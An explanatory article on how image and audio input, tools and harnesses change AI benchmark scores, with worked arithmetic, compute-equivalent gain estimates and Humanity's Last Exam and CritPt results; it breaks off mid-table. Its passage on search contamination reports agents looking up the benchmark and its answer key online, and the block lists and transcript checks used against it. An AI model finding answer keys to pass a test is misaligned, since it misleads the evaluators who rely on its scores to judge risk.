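# How image input, sound and tools raise AI evaluation scores, and whether risk assessments should expect it

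## What changes when a text-only model is given images, sound or tools?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. The first widely used ones handled only text, so a user with a question about a chart or a recording had to describe it in words. Many current models also accept photographs, diagrams and recorded speech, and can use other programs to search the web, run code or operate equipment. The same model can score very differently on the same test with and without these additions. This matters because companies and governments use test scores to judge how dangerous a model might be.

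A *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or video. A *text-only model* takes in and produces only text, and a *multimodal model* handles more than one modality. A *tool* is an external program, information source or device that a model can call, such as a search engine, a laboratory robot or a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes). Adding a modality changes what the model itself can take in or produce, while a tool stays outside the model and exchanges messages with it.

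### How a picture or a sound reaches the model

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software first cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. In Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, the table has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In the family's 12-billion-parameter version, each entry is a list of 3,840 numbers. The rest of the network processes the resulting sequence of vectors, which can include vectors made from any other kind of data, as long as they have the right length.

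Images usually enter the model through an encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that patch-based encoders cut the image into small squares, turn each square into a vector, and then combine information across the vectors, so that each one reflects its surroundings as well as its own pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, the previous generation, turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256. A final multiplication resizes each vector to the width of the word vectors, and the 256 "visual tokens" then join the words in the prompt.

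Scores can depend heavily on the maximum number of vectors a model may use to represent an image. In Gemma 4, this limit can be set from 70 to 1,120. Lowering it from 1,120 to 280 reduced the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 88.4 to 58.7 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about posters crowded with text and figures. The same change reduced its score only from 69.1 to 67.7 on MMMU Pro, which asks questions with pictures from many academic subjects. A full description of a test therefore includes this limit, not just whether the model had image input.

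Sound, like images, is converted into vectors for the model. *OmniVinci* (2025) gives the figures for one common type of audio encoder. Software divides a 30-second clip into 3,000 short slices that start 10 milliseconds apart and measures the strength of 128 frequency bands in each. The encoder then condenses these measurements into 750 vectors. An hour of audio produces about 90,000 vectors, which is more than some models can handle. Thirty seconds of speech contain perhaps 75 words, so the sound takes up several times as much of the model's input as its transcript would.

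Some recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cuts sound into 40-millisecond chunks, each a list *x* of 640 microphone readings. It multiplies each chunk by *W*, a table of learned weights with 3,840 rows and 640 columns, and the resulting vector *v* = *Wx* enters the model. It handles image patches in much the same way. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the first 12 of this model's 48 layers have learned to act much like a separate encoder, processing sound and images almost regardless of what else is in the prompt.

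A pipeline instead converts sound or pictures to text before the language model starts. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes the earlier Voice Mode of its chatbot ChatGPT as three models in a row: one transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. GPT-4 therefore received only the words, without the tone of voice, the number of speakers or any noise in the room. OpenAI replaced the three models with GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound together. Information is lost in the same way when a person or a captioning program describes a picture for a text-only model, which receives only the details the describer chose to include.

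When a model receives audio directly instead of a transcript, information about the speaker's voice can survive inside it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) fed 4,620 recorded utterances to Gemma 4 and fitted simple linear predictors to the model's internal vectors. By the fourth layer, a predictor could recover the pitch of the voice with an *R*² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and other predictors could tell the speakers apart. A plain transcript carries neither pitch nor speaker identity. The experiment shows that this information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to answer questions.

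Current voice products mix the two designs. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes GPT-Live, in which one model listens and speaks directly and hands harder reasoning and tool use to a separate model such as GPT-5.5. A test of GPT-Live therefore measures both models at once.

### What happens in a tool call

On the model's side a tool call is only more writing. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example:

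1. An application sends the model the question, together with a written description of a tool named get_weather, which needs a location.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of an answer: the name of the tool, and "Paris" as the location.
3. The application picks out the request and runs the code that looks up the weather.
4. It adds the result, 25 degrees, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
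5. The model writes its reply, or a further request, and then the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." For some common tools, such as web search, the developer's own servers run the tool and return the result to the model, and the user may see little more than the final answer. The result can be text, a file or an image, but only a model with image input can use an image. A text-only model can write code that draws a graph, but it cannot inspect the graph. The effect of one addition can therefore depend on another, and a test that adds them one at a time may miss their combined effect.

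Connecting a tool doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but earlier training still affects how well the model uses the tool. Anthropic trained its model Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular formats for editing files, running commands and controlling a browser, and reports that Claude calls tools in these formats more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

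### Benchmarks, harnesses and elicitation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, appears often in this field. In Google DeepMind's tests, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 19.5 on this benchmark without web search and 26.5 with it. A smaller Gemma 4 model's score rose from 8.7 to 17.2.

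The *harness* is the software that runs a model through such a test. It gives the model tools and memory, passes requests and results back and forth, and controls when the test stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the whole apparatus, including the parts that record each step and grade the outcome. A published score depends on both the model and the harness, since a poorly designed harness can lower a good model's score.

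*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get the best performance a model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes methods ranging from carefully written prompts to external tools. The purpose is to avoid underestimating what people could use a model to achieve, since a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that testers made too little effort. *The Elicitation Game*, which compares elicitation techniques, reports that people have in numerous cases found unnoticed abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

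### When does an ability arrive?

A developer can *build in* an ability during training, for example by training one network on text and images together. A developer can also add it later by *light fine-tuning*. The standard method, as Harwath and colleagues describe it, joins a finished text model to a finished encoder through a small connecting layer. The developer may then train only the connector, or a small set of extra parameters. Some developers retrain the whole network at this stage, which is no longer light fine-tuning. Finally, a developer can *switch on* an ability in the product without changing the model, by connecting a tool, putting a transcriber in front of the model, or giving the public access to an input the model could already accept.

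GPT-4 is the standard example of how far apart these dates can be. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) puts the end of training in 2022. The training data already included images, but OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 with text input only. That month it also began to give early access to image input, and Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, started a trial with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September the group had grown to 16,000. OpenAI announced the broad release on 25 September 2023 in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Paying subscribers would get image input over the next two weeks. In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI judged that image input did not meaningfully alter the model's capabilities in the gravest risk categories.

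GPT-4's ability to interpret images dates from its training in 2022, but subscribers only got access to it in the autumn of 2023, so it seemed sudden to them. The ability also changed somewhat before release, because OpenAI reduced errors during a trial and trained the model to refuse certain requests about people in photographs. The September release also included voice, but OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, first turned the user's words into text, so the network received images directly and speech only as a transcript.

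### Two meanings of "jump"

When people say that a score "jumped", they can mean two things. The *with-and-without gap* is the difference between one model's scores on a test with and without an added input or tool. Some researchers convert this gap into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. A *break in trend* is a new model's score that is clearly above what was expected for that date from earlier models' scores.

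Either can occur without the other. For example, suppose the best models of three successive years scored 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark, so a straight line predicts 70 for the fourth year.

| Invented case | Earlier models had the tool? | New model with the tool | New model without it | With-and-without gap | Break in trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool | Yes | 70 | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Better model | Yes | 85 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
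| New tool | No | 85 | 70 | 15 | 15 |

When the tool is familiar, it adds 25 points to the model's score, but the score still matches the trend because every earlier score also included the tool's help. The better model scores 15 points above the trend, and none of that gain comes from the tool. The difference between scores with and without the tool explains the break from the trend only when the tool is new. An observer who has only the headline scores (40, 50, 60, then 85) cannot tell whether the jump came from a better model or a new tool. Telling them apart requires a second run without the tool and a record of the conditions under which the earlier models were tested.

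Such records matter more now that leading models come with these additions built in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 describe GPT-6.1 Terra as a model for visual reasoning, computer use and writing, and GPT-6 can begin an answer while still using tools. The additions don't all arrive at once, though, and ChatGPT began accepting uploaded audio files only on 6 October. Testers now mostly have to set up text-only conditions themselves. OpenAI's interface has a setting that makes a model behave as if it had no tools, and Google DeepMind marks its Gemma 4 results on a mathematics competition "no tools".

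Testers can also keep the questions the same and change the modality. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used a speech synthesiser to read existing text questions to the model, then scored the wording of its replies. This method works for trivia but works badly for equations or code, which are hard to read aloud.

A multimodal model tested without images still differs from a text-only model because its training included images, and often tool use, which may have shaped how it handles plain text. The gap between its scores with and without images measures what the images contribute to that model during the test. It is weaker evidence of how the score of a model trained only on text would change if the model were given images or tools.

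## Why can one added input or tool change a score so much?

An added input or tool raises a score when it removes an obstacle to finishing the task. It may supply information the model lacks, take over a step the model often gets wrong, show the model the results of its work so it can correct mistakes, or let the model act outside the conversation. The size of the gain depends on how well the model handles the rest of the task and how the test awards points.

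### Four ways an addition can help

The simplest reason is that the added input or tool can supply information the model lacks. A model cannot learn today's date from any amount of old text. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calendar, a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a separate question-answering program. On questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3 with its tools and 5.9 with them blocked. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, scored 0.8. An image helps in the same way when a question is about a graph whose values are not in the text.

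*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested whether tools raise scores because of the information they provide. The experimenters gave models tools for finding the part of a program that matters for a task, then hid the relevant lines in the tools' output. Wherever they could estimate the effect, hiding the lines removed at least 76% of the gain.

An addition can also replace a step where the model often makes mistakes. A language model may set up a calculation correctly but get the arithmetic wrong, an error a calculator avoids. On ASDiv, a set of math word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4 with tools and 14.8 without them, while GPT-3 scored 14.0. GPT-J scored 7.5 before it was fine-tuned into Toolformer, so about 7 of the 33 points gained came from the fine-tuning and the rest from the calculator. Language models also make mistakes when recalling facts. On one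 test of completing factual statements, the question-answering program raised Toolformer's score from 34.9 to 53.5.

Feedback lets a model check and correct its work. A model with a code interpreter can run its program, read any error message and try again, whereas a model without one has to get everything right the first time. How often this succeeds depends on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that when a tool returned an error partway through a level 2 question on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, between 38% and 57% of attempts still ended in a correct answer across three harnesses. Toolformer could make only one tool call per question, so it could not reword a search that returned nothing useful. Schick and colleagues give this and a crude search engine as likely reasons why it scored 48.8 on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with GPT-3's 65.9.

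Finally, an added tool can let a model do something it could otherwise only describe, such as make a chemical. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. Without the equipment, GPT-4 would score zero on a test that requires the finished substance, however much chemistry it knows.

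One tool often helps in several of these ways. A code interpreter, for example, does arithmetic, reads data files and returns error messages, so comparing scores with and without it measures only the combined effect of all three.

### The arithmetic of a ten-step task

Suppose a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and all ten must succeed. One step is reading a value from an image. If the model succeeds at that step with probability *q* and at each of the other nine with probability *r*, it completes the task with probability *q* × *r*⁹. A text-only model working from a vague description of the image might have *q* = 10%, and image input might raise *q* to 90%.

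| Success rate at each of the other nine steps | Whole task, image step at 10% | Whole task, image step at 90% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 3.9% | 34.9% | 31.0 |
| 99% | 9.1% | 82.2% | 73.1 |

Image input multiplies the success rate by nine in every row, but the gain is tiny when the text-only rate is close to zero. On a test of 100 such tasks, the model in the top row would most likely score zero both with and without the image, and a tester could reasonably conclude that images do not help. For a model that is 90% reliable on each of the other nine steps, the same input adds 31 points. Much of that gain depends on earlier progress at those nine steps, which is hard to see from the text-only score of 3.9%.

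Feedback has a different arithmetic, because it can raise the success rate at every step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a model that checks each step before moving on. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right at first, *c* the chance that the check catches an error, and *r* now the chance that the model then repairs it. Let *f* be the chance that the check flags a correct step by mistake, and *b* the chance that the needless correction breaks it. The success rate per step becomes

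*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and *c* = 80%, *r* = 75%, *f* = 5% and *b* = 50%, checking raises the success rate per step to 93.75% and the success rate over ten steps from 35% to 52%. If the check flags 30% of correct steps (*f* = 30%), the rate per step falls to 82.5% and the ten-step rate to 15%. The same feedback tool can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones.

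### Do stronger models always gain more?

In the table, the stronger model gains more because image reading is still its weak point. If a later model reads the image correctly 85% of the time without the addition and succeeds at 99% of the other steps, raising the image step to 90% adds fewer than 5 points. So one addition can help a weak model a little, a better model a lot, and a model that already does well without it only a little.

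Experiments have found both parts of this pattern. Schick and colleagues tested their method on models of five sizes, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The smallest gained almost nothing from the calculator or the question-answering program. Gains became clear at about 775 million parameters and were still large in the biggest model. With the code-finding tools, by contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model gained less than smaller ones. According to *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, it made better use of the code it saw but had less room to improve.

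A theoretical result points to a similar decline. Scaffolds are programs that organise many calls to a model, for example to search through possible solutions. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that, under an assumption from complexity theory, some scaffolds can solve problems that a model of the same size cannot solve alone with a short chain of reasoning. In the paper's experiments, larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed this gap. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calls the relation between model size and harness gains contested. It cites a survey of 66 model-harness combinations in which the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another.

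A decline in a tool's benefit is most plausible where a larger model can learn to do the task without the tool, as with arithmetic. It is much less plausible where the tool supplies information that did not exist during training or performs an action that needs equipment.

### What if the steps are not independent?

Steps in a task rarely succeed or fail independently, though assuming they do makes calculation easier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, 50% if a single coin toss decides both and heads means success at each, and never if heads means success at one and tails means success at the other.

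This changes the conclusion about weak models in the ten-step task. Suppose the nine other steps always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on understanding the same subject. A model that gets each of those steps right 50% of the time then completes the whole task 5% of the time with poor image reading and 45% with good image reading. That is a gain of 40 percentage points, compared with 0.16 when the steps were treated as independent. A weak model can therefore gain a lot if its other failures are concentrated in certain tasks and it gets every step except image reading right in the rest.

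In practice, failures cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it attempted them singly. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result. The other likely cause is that a model able to handle the early tasks in a simulated service could usually handle the later ones too.

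Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when the text they are given already contains their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone did not fix this, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding system built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference, since they produce more failed edits. Still, if a tester measures later steps in runs where the model has already misread the image, the success rates may be too low. Multiplying those rates would then underestimate what image input adds.

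Similar reasoning has been applied to how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an AI agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task stays constant. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk per step and half carry 20%, the average risk at the start is 10.5%. After 20 steps nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average is about 1.3%.

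Success rates for separate steps are therefore a poor substitute for running the whole task with and without the added input or tool. They can explain why a large gap between the two scores is possible, but they don't determine how large it is.

### Can the scoring rule create the jump?

A debate about larger models is relevant to this question. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

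*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric produces many such jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right, its accuracy is about *p* to the power *L*. Suppose successive models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump, even though the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

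Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvements. When they added more test questions, even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly assumes tokens are independent, and they do not conclude that emergent abilities are impossible.

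Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability of the right answer can rise in small models while accuracy stays flat. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps in accuracy, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give partial credit for. But classification accuracy also has a threshold, since an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored one family of models on the probabilities it gave to the options, the jumps on these tasks disappeared.

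Later work has found that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models at each size, varying only their random starting conditions. At many sizes, their scores on additions longer than those in training fell into a high group and a low group, so an apparent jump between two sizes could reflect which group each model happened to be in. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some but not all cases.

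The argument about metrics also applies to the size of a gain from an added input or tool. Suppose the ten-step task awards a tenth of a point for each successful step. Image input raises the strong model's average from 0.82 to 0.90 and the weak model's from 0.46 to 0.54, so both gain 8 points out of 100. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the strong model gains 31 points and the weak model gains 0.16. All-or-nothing scoring also hides how close the strong model already was to completing the task, because its score of 3.9% before image input looks like near-total failure.

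The argument is compatible with a real gain. Schaeffer and colleagues explained how gradual change across a series of models can look abrupt. When a tester gives one model image input, the success rate on a step really does go from 10% to 90% at once, and the improvement remains under partial credit. Partial credit is also not always the better measure. A user who needs a working program gets little from nine-tenths of one, so an abrupt rise in the pass rate can be an abrupt rise in usefulness.

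Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it helps only models above a certain size, which is more relevant to added inputs and tools. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning began to help at roughly 100 billion parameters, and using supplied documents to check facts began to help at about 7 billion. In Toolformer, tools similarly began to help at 775 million parameters. The experiment covered only five model sizes, and its mathematics tests marked answers either right or wrong, so the scoring may account for part of the apparent threshold. Either way, finding that a tool doesn't help a small model is weak evidence about whether it would help a larger one.

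### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a trivia test are not the same improvement. To compare additions across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the addition.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the addition.
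3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute a model without the addition would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C*′/*C*.

The method assumes that developers train the models in the most compute-efficient way. *C*′ is hard to estimate because a model with exactly the right performance rarely exists. A lower bound is easier to find. If a small model with the addition beats a larger model without it, the gain exceeds the ratio of their training compute.

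Toolformer's base model was trained with about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual statements, mathematics and dates, so its gain there was above 20. On open question answering it lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with 7 times Toolformer's compute, so the gain was above 7. On translation it did not improve significantly, a gain of about 1. Fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

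The date questions also show a weakness of the measure. GPT-3 scored 0.8 on them, lower than the 3.9 that the much smaller GPT-J scored without tools. More training compute was not improving the score, so the true *C*′ may not exist, and "above 20" partly reflects how little compute helps on this test.

*WebGPT* (2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, raises similar difficulties. Its training data included about 6,200 human demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues interpret the results as showing that using eight times as many demonstrations improved answers more than enlarging the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. They put the gain at about 13. That figure measures the value of more training in using the browser, not the value of having one.

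A second estimate for WebGPT is above 220. It comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and includes the effect of generating several answers and submitting the one a scoring model ranks highest. According to Wei and colleagues, TruthfulQA's designers chose questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. As with the dates, a very high gain may mainly mean that extra compute did little to raise the score.

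The table gives some of these estimates, which come from a 2023 survey of additions made after a model's main training, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers and better fine-tuning data.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Above 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | About the same |
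| WebGPT's browser training | About 13 | About 0.01% | About the same |
| Retrieval of similar text from a database | Above 43 on one dataset, almost nothing on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Writing out reasoning | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible programs | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |

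Most of the additions surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some additions made the model much more expensive to run, which training costs don't include. Because later additions could raise a model's abilities further, Davidson and colleagues proposed including a safety buffer in release decisions.

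The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other papers, whose authors had reasons to choose favourable benchmarks. Two of the estimates, including the one for Toolformer, compared models from different families, so differences in design and training data also affected the ratio. Some of the larger models were trained too little for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for written-out reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller.

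Most gains were also narrow. A calculator that improves a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would does not bring the same gain on other tasks. The gains from several additions probably cannot be multiplied together, though Davidson and colleagues had too little data to test this. Expressing a gain in training compute is also meaningless when a model cannot do the task at all without the addition, as with the chemistry robot.

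Newer estimates mostly concern other improvements. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates the gain from training models to reason at length before they answer. The group fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. The central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Part of the gain came from the extra computing the models did while answering, and the group could not extend the method to Google's Gemini models because it had no estimates of their training compute.

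*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that additions after training, including tools, improve efficiency by a further factor of 3 each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses a function of training compute instead of a single ratio, because an improvement can help more at one scale than at another. That fits the ten-step arithmetic, where the same addition helps some models much more than others.

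Comparisons between current models don't need compute figures. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every combination of scaffold-writing model and platform substantially improved its average score, and a good scaffold sometimes raised the score more than replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a stronger model that had no scaffold.

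## How much do tools add on science and engineering problems?

On hard academic questions, web search and code execution have raised the scores of recent models by roughly 4 to 17 percentage points. On research problems in physics, tools raised GPT-5's score by 7 points, more than doubling it, while on some other tests they add less than one point. These gains may not be due to tools alone, because runs with and without tools usually differ in other ways, such as how much computing the model may do and whether it can find the answers online.

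### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some of them with images. Developers often publish one score for the model alone and another for the model with tools, typically web search and a way to run code.

| Model | Published | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 14.9 | 19.0 | 4.1 |
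| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | By October 2026 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |

The scores for the two gpt-oss models, in the first two rows, come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained these text-only models to use a browser and a Python interpreter. The Mythos Preview scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, as reported in a summary titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*. Anthropic gave the model web search, page fetching, code execution and the ability to call tools from inside its own code. The DeepSeek scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a catalogue of published scores, which took them from DeepSeek's model card. The card gives no details of the tools.

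Tools eliminated about 5% of wrong answers for gpt-oss-120b, 7% for gpt-oss-20b, 18% for Mythos Preview and 30% for DeepSeek's model. By this measure, as by the size of the gaps, the strong models of 2026 gained more than the weak models of 2025. This fits the arithmetic of the ten-step task, in which removing one obstacle helps most when the model handles the other steps well. The comparison is loose, though, because the developers used different tools and computing limits.

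For the newest models, the score without tools is often missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports only scores with tools on this test, so readers can't calculate how much tools added. Astra scored 57.2, Claude Opus 5 63.6, Claude Fable 5 63.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0. Scores with tools also seem to have almost stopped rising, since Mythos Preview had already reached 64.7 in April.

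This may be partly because the Fable models' safeguards block some questions in biology and other sensitive fields. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%. Errors in the test's answer key, discussed below, may be another reason.

### Can web search simply find the answers?

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam and many discussions of them are public, so a model with web search may find an answer instead of working it out. Researchers who inspected logs from a set of 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, including science tests, found agents searching for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models.

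Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). On Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests, search agents found copies of the dataset with its answers for about 3% of the questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if the agents had copied all of those answers, their scores would have risen by at most about three points, which is too little to explain a gap of 8 or 17 points. Newer models that search longer than these 2025 agents could find more leaked answers.

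When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked web pages known to discuss the test, both in the search tool and in the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged answers that seemed to come from such pages. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong, which may slightly understate the score, because Mythos Preview might have solved some of those questions by itself. The 7.9-point gap already reflects both measures.

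A block list blocks leaked answers only on pages that testers know about, and it needs constant upkeep. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 devotes an appendix to its block list. A reviewer can also miss a leaked answer on a page that looks like an ordinary source. LLM Reference records no countermeasures for DeepSeek's model, so leaked answers may account for some of the 17.3 points.

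Search can help a model answer a question without leaking the answer. A model that looks up a boiling point is working properly, just as a chemist would be. The benefit of finding such facts carries over to new problems, unlike the benefit of finding an answer key.

### Extra computing and wrong reference answers

Tools also let a model work for longer. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on a question when it had tools, and software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens. Another entry in LLM Reference's catalogue, also for a test with tools, had a limit of 1 million. A longer search gives the model more chances to reconsider its answer, which can help even if the tools return little of value.

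OpenAI's gpt-oss results show how large that effect could be. Users can set these models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much they write before answering. Without tools, moving from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 5.2% to 14.9%. At any one effort setting, tools added at most 4.1 percentage points. To isolate the value of a tool, a tester would have to give the model the same computing budget with and without it.

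Some reference answers are also wrong. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam have untrustworthy answers. Such errors usually hide part of a tool's benefit. Suppose 29% of the reference answers are wrong, and on the remaining questions a model scores 60% without tools and 80% with them. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the reference, its measured scores are 42.6% and 56.8%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14. Leaked answers inflate the measured benefit instead, because a model that finds the answer key gets credit even where the key is wrong.

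Physics has the same problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The question or its reference answer was flawed in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct response in 4, and the model had made an error in only 8.

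They then removed the flawed questions and ran the models again. GPT-5.6-Sol, with tools, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, from 41.0% to 64.9%. The gap grew from 6 points to 14, as expected from the arithmetic, though the models differ in much more than tools. The selection also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because the physicists checked for flaws only in questions that model had failed.

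### Research problems in physics

Search should help much less when the answers have never been published. CritPt is a test of research-level physics. More than 50 physicists wrote new problems for it based on their own research. Its 70 test challenges are meant to resemble small research projects for a junior scientist, and each ends in an answer a program can check. In 2025 the test's creators ran GPT-5 with and without tools, averaging scores over five attempts at each challenge. Others have since tested later models.

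| Model | Tools or harness | CritPt score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | Code interpreter | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | Code interpreter and web search | 12.6 |
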